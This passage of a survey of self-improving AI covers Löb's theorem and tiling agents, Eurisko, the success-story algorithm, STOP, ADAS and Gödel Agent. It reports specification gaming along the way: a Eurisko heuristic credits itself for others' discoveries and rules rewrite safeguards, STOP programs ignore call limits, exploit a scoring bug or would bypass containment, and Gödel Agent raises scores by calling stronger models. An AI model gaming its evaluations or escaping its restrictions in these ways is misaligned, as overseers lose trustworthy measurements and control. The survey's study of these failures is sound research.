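1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, because it can check the proof. Combining the two gives a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Together with step 1, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
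3. But $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$ is what $L$ says, so $T$ has just proved $L$.
4. $T$ can check that proof, so it proves $\Box L$. By step 2, it then proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is the false statement $0 = 1$, then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves $0 = 1$ and so is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

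### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI connected Löb's theorem to self-modification in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. They called the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for such agents the Löbian obstacle.

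*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action if it also supplies a proof, in a formal theory $T$, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. People who believe that $T$ proves only truths can see that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than the default.

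Suppose the agent considers installing a better suggester and leaving everything else alone. It tries to justify the change by the argument that its designers used for the original agent:

1. It reads the new code and proves that, whatever the successor observes, the successor will take either the default action or an action that comes with a valid proof in $T$.
2. If the successor takes the default action, nothing is lost.
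3. If the successor takes another action, the agent knows only that a proof will exist. It can't check that proof now, because the successor will write it later, in response to something it has not yet observed.
4. To conclude that the action really is at least as good as the default, the agent needs $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the claim that this action is at least as good.
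5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for all observations and actions only if it also proves $\varphi$ for all of them. Every possible action would then have to be at least as good as the default, including the most destructive ones.

The argument fails at step 4, even though the change is plainly safe. The agent could avoid the problem by predicting exactly what its successor will do and checking each action itself, but an agent that could do that would hardly need a better successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares use the title phrase, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, to mean an agent's reliable reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Such an agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses actions, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the one it needs most.

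If a designer added an axiom that the system's own theorems are true, the enlarged system would be inconsistent and could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much self-trust with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory (ZFC) can't complete this argument because it can't assume that its later proofs will be correct, so it presses the button.

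An agent can safely approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven such rewrites, the latest successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another by this method. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending sequence of levels is finite.

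Each step down also reduces what the agent can prove. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a branching "hydra" that keeps growing new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always wins against a hydra of any particular height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. Adding the axiom that arithmetic's theorems are true makes the general result provable. If an agent with this stronger system is replaced by a successor with only ordinary arithmetic, the successor can't prove the general result.

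### Whether the obstacle reaches the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent that remains a Gödel machine by default. They argue that if a rewrite would produce another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the current machine has to evaluate a program that will act on proofs the new machine has not yet written, and it cannot show that those proofs will be correct.

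The target theorem also compares the rewrite with carrying on unchanged, which causes a second problem. The machine can't prove its own axioms consistent, so it can't rule out that its unchanged self will prove something false. An inconsistent system can prove any policy useful, so the unchanged machine might adopt the best policy by luck. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is.

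Schmidhuber replies that a target theorem already covers all later changes. This is true of any target theorem the machine proves, but it doesn't follow that the machine can prove one. The more future behaviour a theorem covers, the more the machine has to establish about its own later proofs.

Theorem 4.1's assumption that the axioms are consistent doesn't help either. A human reader can reasonably grant this assumption, but the machine can use it in a proof only if it is among the axioms. A designer could add it, but the machine still couldn't prove that the enlarged set of axioms is consistent. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, which doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite. The obstacle makes a Gödel machine with sound axioms more likely to leave its code unchanged than to make a harmful rewrite.

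Some rewrites still seem able to pass. In Schmidhuber's lever example, no action yields more reward than pressing the lever, so a program that only presses it needs no further proofs. The machine can prove that switching to this program is better without trusting its future proofs, because the unchanged machine could never get more reward per press and would lose reward while it delayed. The obstacle applies to rewrites that leave the machine able to keep improving itself, which open-ended self-improvement requires.

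The machine's limited running time may weaken the obstacle too. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a machine that runs for a trillion cycles will never read a proof with more than a trillion symbols. For any fixed length, $T$ can in principle show that proofs up to that length are reliable by checking every candidate, but this would take far longer than the machine's running time. Logicians know much shorter proofs of some such statements, though it is unclear whether they would be short enough here.

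### Partial solutions and their costs

Several proposals try to reverse the descent by having each system trust the next one up, so that the line of successors never runs out. The simplest version, in which $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, $T_1$ trusts $T_2$, and so on by the same rule, fails. $T_0$ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in $T_1$ by raising every index by one. Since $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, it therefore also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

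Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this by having each $T_n$ trust $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The system can check any particular $n$, but it can't prove that the condition holds for every $n$, so it can't raise all the indices at once. The agent can then approve successors indefinitely, but it also proves that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

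Another proposal from the same paper uses a system that contains an unknown whole number $k$. If a successor proves an action safe for $k$ steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for $k - 1$ steps, as long as $k$ is above zero. From outside the system, $k$ can be chosen to be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what an actual agent would believe about $k$.

Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each system proves that the next can be trusted on a limited class of claims. Fallenstein and Soares consider this more promising. The claims must have the form "for every $t$, some computable check succeeds", such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world". A claim about expected reward can take this form if rewards are computable and the agent gives distant ones less and less weight. The agent can then compare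 plans over finite stretches of the future, assuming that the new plan earns the most it possibly could after each stretch ends. If the claim is false, the check will fail for some long enough stretch.

These results also require that the agent can prove certain facts about its environment, such as that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that environments described by causal graphs with a specific structure meet the requirements. This is a useful worked case, but a proof about a causal graph helps a real agent only if the graph describes its world correctly, which is the same problem that arose with the file tool.

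Replacing proof with probability would let an agent be confident in its successor without being certain. Paul Christiano and colleagues built such a system in 2013, but Fallenstein found that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Researchers have continued to look for probabilistic versions of tiling. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it suits reasoning about source code and that self-improving systems will probably use it when they need very high confidence in what a future version will do.

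A fixed checker avoids the need for self-trust, because the system never has to approve a replacement for it. Hutter's designs use a fixed proof searcher, which therefore can never improve. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, with statistics in place of proof. Its system, SEA, can modify only its scaffold and a small add-on that steers a frozen model. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test whose guarantee holds no matter when the system stops collecting data. All the tests share one fixed error budget, so making more changes does not raise the permitted risk of error. The designer doesn't need axioms about future bug reports. However, the system accepts some chance of a mistake, and its tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

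## Eurisko and the success-story algorithm: keeping changes that measure well

Two systems older than the Gödel machine changed themselves without first proving that the changes would help. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It scored its own rules and adjusted the scores based on results. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and two colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which undid any change that wasn't followed by a higher rate of reward.

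### Rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the program Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By altering and combining concepts, it reached arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Then it began to produce duds, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat suspected that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, suited number theory badly, and AM had no way to change them.

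Eurisko, the program Lenat describes in *EURISKO*, stores everything it knows in "units", each with a list of named slots. A unit might stand for a mathematical operation, a weapon in a game or a heuristic. In a heuristic's unit, one slot holds a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another holds a fuller test, and others hold actions such as defining a new concept. Because heuristics have the same format as everything else, a heuristic that modifies concepts can also modify heuristics, including itself.

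In one of Lenat's examples, Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times. This triggered a second heuristic, which was to try generalising anything that had often worked. A third heuristic then replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test with OR. The new version passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the fuller test no more often than before, so the change was no improvement. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising the quick test. Since most of these were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first, and a variant of the second, became permanent.

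To assign credit, Eurisko gave units a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. Lenat lists factors in this number, such as how much computing time a unit had wasted and how many changes to it had been useful, but he gives no formula. Each unit also recorded which person or heuristic had created it.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but then found that whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had trouble preventing this kind of fault because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code out of their reach. Language-model agents have since gamed their scores in similar ways.

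Eurisko's main control loop was also a unit, so in principle Eurisko could rewrite it too. Lenat reports that the program's attempts to do so always caused bugs.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship has about 50 design parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could search all the possible fleets. The battles need little skill, and the better-designed fleet usually wins.

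Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and listed the differences between winner and loser. From these it derived several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It checked the rules against records of past battles. If more than one fit the records, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The winning rules guided the next round of changes.

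According to Johnson, after about 10,000 simulated battles Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 fast ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, but the opponent lost 19 of its 20. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, and most opponents resigned early.

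Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would not have been enough in the first year, but some of Eurisko's heuristics still applied, including one that recommended nearly extreme designs. Its new fleet won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

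The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko built on what it had learned, since rules from the first year appear to have shortened the search in the second. But Lenat never ran the 1982 search without those rules, so it is unknown how much they shortened it.

Lenat was part of Eurisko's selection process. He let the program run overnight and went through the results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised some whose value it had missed and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The tournaments therefore don't show what Eurisko could have done without him.

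They also don't show how much the self-modification contributed. An ablation, meaning a control run with one component removed, would have helped. Lenat reports something close to one from another project, in which Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals. He says, without giving figures, that there was almost no progress when mutations were random, but rapid progress when learned heuristics guided them, for instance by changing related traits together.

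### Why progress ran out

Lenat first thought AM declined because it lacked heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. He meant Eurisko to supply them, but for years its attempts to modify heuristics gave terrible results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown reconsidered AM's original success and attributed much of it to how AM represented its concepts.

AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of a "set of sets" was, in effect, "a set whose elements are all sets". Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives another sensible concept, a list of lists. Lisp expresses mathematics so compactly that even a blind edit to a short definition often produces a useful concept. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful.

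Edits to heuristics worked less well from the start. Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, often with more than a page of code in each. Lenat gradually split these into dozens of specialised slots, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce good heuristics again.

Someone had to keep making this repair, because the pieces grew as knowledge accumulated and the slots needed splitting again. Eurisko could define some new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat also did much of this work. In 500 hours on mathematics, the program considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that elementary mathematics might be too well explored, or that his way of organising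 it was too rigid.

His explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it properly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies examined why it had succeeded and then stalled. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM had not led to the generation of automated super-mathematicians it seemed to promise. By then Lenat had turned to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, because he believed that learning programs could not scale up without such knowledge.

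### The success-story criterion

Eurisko evaluated changes using both scores and Lenat's opinion. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) replaced both with a single measure, reward per unit of time.

Like a Gödel machine, a learner that uses the success-story algorithm has a single life, which starts at time 0. Its policy is a set of adjustable values, typically probabilities, that determine what it does next. Learning means changing these values. A change that takes a long time to work out must bring enough extra reward to make up for that time. Before each change, the learner saves the old values so that it can restore them.

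Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_V$ be the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm enforces this condition:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} \;<\; \cdots \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

Each fraction is the average reward per time step from one change up to the present. The average since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the first change must be higher than the average over the agent's whole life.

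The algorithm tests the newest change first. If that change passes, it and all the older ones stay. If it fails, the algorithm restores the old values and tests the next newest, continuing until a change passes or none is left. Changes made between the same two checkpoints are kept or undone together. The algorithm can stop at the first pass because the older changes passed the same test at earlier checkpoints, and because the average reward since one change exceeds the average since the previous change exactly when reward came faster after the newer change than between the two.

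Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100, B at step 200 and C at step 300, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. It earns 10 units of reward before A, 20 between A and B, and 30 between B and C, so A and B pass their first checkpoints easily. After C, its reward falls. The table shows the averages at step 400 if the learner earns 15 units after C and if it earns only 5.

| Average reward per step since | 15 units after C | 5 units after C |
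|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 75/400 = 0.188 | 65/400 = 0.163 |
| Change A | 65/300 = 0.217 | 55/300 = 0.183 |
| Change B | 45/200 = 0.225 | 35/200 = 0.175 |
| Change C | 15/100 = 0.150 | 5/100 = 0.050 |

In the first case, the average reward since C is below the average since B, so the algorithm undoes C. A and B pass the test, so it keeps them. In the second case, it undoes C and then B as well, because the average since B (0.175) is below the average since A (0.183). Reward rose from 0.20 to 0.30 per step when B was introduced, but the average since B also includes the damage from C.

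The same rule can also credit a change for later changes it makes possible. If change A earns little reward itself but enables change B, all the reward after B counts towards A's average. The criterion measures whether early learning helps later learning, which a test score taken right after a change can't show.

The weakness of the success-story algorithm is that the learner has only one history, so it can't test what would have happened without a given change. It may keep a useless change because the tasks became easier, or drop a good one because they became harder. A change that passed by luck may fail at a later checkpoint, but the learner can't remove it without removing every later change too.

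### What the algorithm achieved

Schmidhuber and colleagues first added the algorithm to a learner with a fixed improver. The learner searched for short programs to steer an agent through a maze of 23 by 23 squares. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner made that program's instructions more likely in future searches. The maze had seven goals, and the experimenters introduced the harder ones in stages.

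Searching from scratch took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. When the learner carried its probabilities over from stage to stage, an entire run, with 40 rounds of goal-finding, took 1.82 million steps. Adding the success-story algorithm reduced this to 873,000. The last two versions form a real ablation, because they used the same learner with and without undoing, each at its best learning rate. The version with undoing ended with 63 changes still in place, compared with 996 without it.

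Undoing helped most when the learner had adapted too closely to an earlier goal. The shortest program for the fifth goal ended with "walk until blocked, then turn right", and after that goal the learner strongly favoured that ending. The shortest program for the sixth goal instead needed a jump back to an earlier instruction at that point. As the learner went without reward, its recent average reward fell, and the algorithm undid changes until jumps became likely enough again.

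A second learner was self-referential. It ran simple instructions such as "add" and "multiply", choosing each one according to its policy. One instruction raised a probability in that policy, so the learner could change how often and where it made further changes. It had to compute a series of functions from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials, whereas the researchers estimated that random search would need about $10^{17}$. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, about 200 remained in effect.

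That comparison with random search overstates the benefit of self-modification, because only the learner practised on easier functions first. The learner made self-modifying instructions much more frequent early in its life and rarer near the end, when there was little left to learn. But Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to tell how much it had learned to modify itself better. They did not test a version that could change its behaviour but not its way of learning.

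In another experiment, two such learners had to find keys and open doors for each other in a simulated building. The average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60 over about a billion instruction cycles. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, failed at the task.

### Later designs and undoing

The Gödel machine has no built-in undo, though a later rewrite could restore the old code. STOP, a language-model system from 2023, also has no undo step and passes each new improver straight to the next round. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, starts each round from the best-scoring version so far, which drops a bad edit without reversing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't undo edits either, but its archive limits the effects of a bad edit to the agent that has it and that agent's descendants. The success-story algorithm's other idea, judging a change by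 its later effects, reappears in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

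## STOP and Gödel Agent: language models rewriting the program around them

Lenat had to keep splitting Eurisko's rules into shorter pieces, because blind edits to a page of code rarely produced anything useful. A language model trained on code can often make a sensible edit to a whole page at once. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rewrite the program that called GPT-4. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that replaces parts of its own code while it runs. Neither system changed the model's weights. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones used in these papers, so the reported scores are mainly of historical interest.

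### How STOP works

STOP is built around improvers. An improver $I$ is a program that takes a utility function $u$, a starting solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution $s' = I(u, s, L)$ that should have higher utility. Solutions are also programs, and $u$ runs them and scores the results.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver, the seed improver $I_0$, by hand. It gives the model the starting solution and a description of $u$, prompts it for several better versions, scores each one with $u$, and returns the best.

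Because an improver is a program, it can also receive its own source code as the solution to improve. For this it needs a utility function that scores improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility, which is the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

The whole algorithm is a short loop:

```
I ← seed improver
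repeat T times:
    I ← I(û, source code of I, L)
return I
```

Here is one round, with invented candidates and scores:

1. The seed improver receives its own source code and the meta-utility, and puts the code and a description of the meta-utility into a prompt.
2. GPT-4 writes three candidate improvers. Candidate A adds an instruction to double-check the code. Candidate B keeps the three best programs found so far and asks GPT-4 to refine them. Candidate C has a bug.
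3. The seed improver calls the meta-utility on each candidate. To score B, the meta-utility runs B on a programming task five times. Each time, B starts from the same weak program, prompts GPT-4 for better ones and returns its best, which $u$ then scores.
4. The averages are 60% for A, 68% for B and 0% for C. The seed improver returns B, which becomes $I_1$.

In the next round, B receives its own source code and searches for its own replacement by refining the three best candidates. The edit from the first round therefore changes how the second round searches, which makes STOP self-referential. The loop never checks that a new improver beats the old one, so a round can produce a worse improver. Every candidate has to attempt the task several times, and one round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

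The meta-utility measures how well an improver writes ordinary programs, and Zelikman and colleagues assumed that an improver that does this well will also be good at writing improvers. Measuring the second skill directly looks circular, since it means judging an improver by the improvers it writes, which also need judging. In an appendix, they avoid the circle with a weighted coin. Let $M$ be a program that produces a solution for any utility function it receives, and let $\tilde{u}(M)$ be its average score on ordinary tasks. Then

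$$u^\lambda(M) = \begin{cases} \tilde{u}(M) & \text{with probability } \lambda, \\ u^\lambda\big(M(u^\lambda)\big) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda. \end{cases}$$

If the coin lands heads, $M$ works on the ordinary tasks; if it lands tails, $M$ writes a successor, and the next toss determines what the successor does. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the process uses two programs on average, one to write a successor and one to do the tasks. This measure would credit a program for what its successors achieve, much as the success-story algorithm credits a change for later changes. The experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

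### What STOP gained

The main task was learning parity with noise. Each instance uses 10-bit strings and hides a subset of the positions. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0100100010 has three 1s in them, so its label is 1. A solution gets 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings. Guessing gets about half right. Computer scientists believe the problem is intractable for long strings, but 10 bits allow only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all.

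With GPT-4, programs from the seed improver averaged about 61% accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times and tested the improvers on 50 instances not used in the search. The average score rose over the first three rounds, though individual runs did not always improve steadily.

The improver might still have worked well only on parity. A theorem in the paper limits how far an improver's average score on the training tasks can differ from its expected score on new tasks of the same kind. But for an improver of 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100, the theorem requires roughly 460,000 training tasks to guarantee a difference below 10 points. STOP trained on only five copies of one task, so evidence that the improver generalizes has to come from experiment. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a parity run, on five other tasks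 without changing it further.

| Task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a competition puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities cheaply) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying many logical conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
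| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks. None of these tasks had influenced the choice of improver, so best-of-many bias doesn't explain the gains. However, a typical run might have produced a weaker improver.

Its source code suggests a more ordinary explanation for part of the gain. The improver asks GPT-4 for a batch of programs at each of three "temperatures", which control how random the model's output is, so it has more candidates to choose from than a single batch provides. Making more calls helps a little by itself. On noisy parity, a simple greedy improver that used its full allowance of calls scored 64.2%, about 3 points above the seed. Zelikman and colleagues did not report the greedy improver's scores on the other five tasks, where the gains were mostly much larger.

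The results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. One GPT-3.5 improver replaced strings at random, with a small probability for each line. This did little harm to a short parity program but damaged the much longer improver. The open model Mixtral also got worse, though more slowly, because most of its edits were harmless changes to prompts and documentation. GPT-3.5 had started at 65%, ahead of GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes through the data.

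### What GPT-4 changed

Most of GPT-4's proposals were standard search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few programs and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also proposed simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program so that the search doesn't get stuck, but does so less often over time. Other proposals improved a program one function at a time.

Many of GPT-4's genetic algorithms could not have worked. They mutated programs by changing random letters and bred them by joining the top of one to the bottom of another, much like the blind edits that had failed in Eurisko. The better versions used GPT-4 to mutate and combine the programs.

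GPT-4 proposed beam searches that resemble Tree of Thoughts, a method published after the model's training data ended in September 2021. The search methods are much older, and Zelikman and colleagues argue only that applying them automatically to a language model's own scaffold was new.

The proposals generally became less ambitious over the rounds, moving from new strategies to refinements such as storing earlier scores. But in round seven of one ten-round run, GPT-4 added a way to alternate between cautious and adventurous search.

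Like Eurisko's H59, some of the programs exploited faults in their scoring. When the experimenters didn't strictly enforce limits on calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. In an early version of the parity test, some programs scored above 1,000% accuracy because they returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape. For example, if 20 predictions are in a column and the 20 answers are in a row, the software compares every prediction with every answer. About half of the 400 comparisons match, and dividing about 200 matches by 20 test strings gives about 1,000%. In a separate test, fewer than 1% of the improvers GPT-4 wrote would have bypassed the restrictions meant to contain their code.

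Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes. They also did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those written by experts.

### ADAS, where the designer stays fixed

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), kept the improver fixed. Their meta-agent ran on GPT-4 and wrote other agents that ran on GPT-3.5. They call the research area ADAS and their algorithm Meta Agent Search, but later papers often use ADAS for both.

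The search starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. In each round, the meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a single Python function. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new. If the code crashes in testing, the meta-agent can try to repair it up to five times. The search then adds the new agent and its score to the archive. It ends after 25 or 30 rounds.

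The archive lets later agents combine earlier ideas. On small grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the best agent asked several simulated experts to criticise an answer before revising it. Parts of that mechanism had appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that didn't score especially well. The best agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. Some of the gain carried over to stronger models. With Claude Sonnet, one of the discovered agents solved 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed one.

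Later tests of ADAS gave mixed results. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that ADAS's scores did not rise steadily over the search. The benefit came mainly from self-consistency, a familiar technique that asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) used ADAS to redesign existing agents and tested the results on held-out tasks. MapGPT's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.4%, but SmartWay's fell from 27.7% to 18.7%.

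Hu and colleagues noted that the meta-agent is itself an agent, so a search could improve it too. They left this for future work.

### How Gödel Agent edits itself

Yin and colleagues describe the difference between ADAS and Gödel Agent with two formulas. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy, meaning the code that solves tasks, let $r_t$ be its score, and let $I$ be the code that improves it. In ADAS and similar systems,

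$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t).$$

The improver $I$ has no time index because it never changes. In Gödel Agent, it appears on both sides:

$$\pi_{t+1},\ I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g),$$

where $g$ is a goal stated in words. The name refers to Schmidhuber's machine, but Gödel Agent proves nothing about its edits. It makes a change and looks at the score.

Gödel Agent is a Python program with a language model that chooses its actions. It can read its own code from memory, test its current policy, replace any part of its code, or start another round of improvement. It replaces code by monkey patching, which means swapping a function for a new version while the program is running. Yin and colleagues wrote the main procedure as a function that calls itself so that each new call uses the latest version, since a loop already in progress would keep running the old code.

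One example is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is $(7 - 8/8) \times 4$. The agent started with a policy that asked a language model for the answer. After six unsuccessful attempts to improve it, the agent replaced it with an ordinary program that tries every combination, and accuracy reached 100%. In other runs it kept the language model and added code to check the answers, which raised accuracy by more than 10%.

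### Results and failures

Yin and colleagues tested the agent on four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues had used. DROP tests reading comprehension and is scored by how much each answer overlaps with the correct one. MGSM consists of mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU of questions on many subjects, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o made the edits, and GPT-3.5 ran the finished policies. The ranges are 95% intervals.

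| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | ADAS | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 |
| GPQA | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 |

Gödel Agent clearly beat ADAS only on MGSM. The two were practically level on MMLU and GPQA. A full set of runs cost about $15 with Gödel Agent and $300 with ADAS.

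An unrestricted version scored far higher, including 90.6% on MGSM, mainly because the agent sent some questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. That edit makes sense if the only goal is a high score, but it makes the higher scores a poor measure of how much the agent improved its own methods.

The restricted version's winning policies were also quite conventional. On MGSM, the final policy asked GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, told it to verify each step, and took the most common answer. This is close to the hand-designed self-consistency agent, which scored 28.2%. Because the two designs are so similar, much of the 36-point gap may come from the wording of the prompt or the required answer format.

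It is also unclear whether being able to edit its improver helped the agent. During the Game of 24 runs, it gave itself more detailed error reports and learned to test changes in parallel, but Yin and colleagues did not measure whether this made its later edits better. On MGSM, they compared the agent with 30 independent samples from GPT-4o, which stayed around 30% while the agent's score climbed. Those samples were generated without feedback, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of a changing improver. A version of Gödel Agent with a fixed improver would have been a better control. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments later included a fixed-improver control modelled on ADAS.

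Gödel Agent relied heavily on parts that people had built in. When Yin and colleagues removed the error-handling code, the agent's MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Removing the tool that let the agent reason before acting lowered the score to 50.8%.

In 100 trials of Gödel Agent on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a policy worse than the starting one. Unlike the success-story algorithm, Gödel Agent has no fixed rule for undoing bad edits, only advice in its prompt to return to the original state if a bug persists. Another four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself, as Eurisko had done when it edited its main control loop. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, guards against this by making the improver editable but keeping the code that edits it fixed, while Hyperagents makes more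 of the improvement procedure editable.

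## SICA: one coding agent that edits its own full codebase

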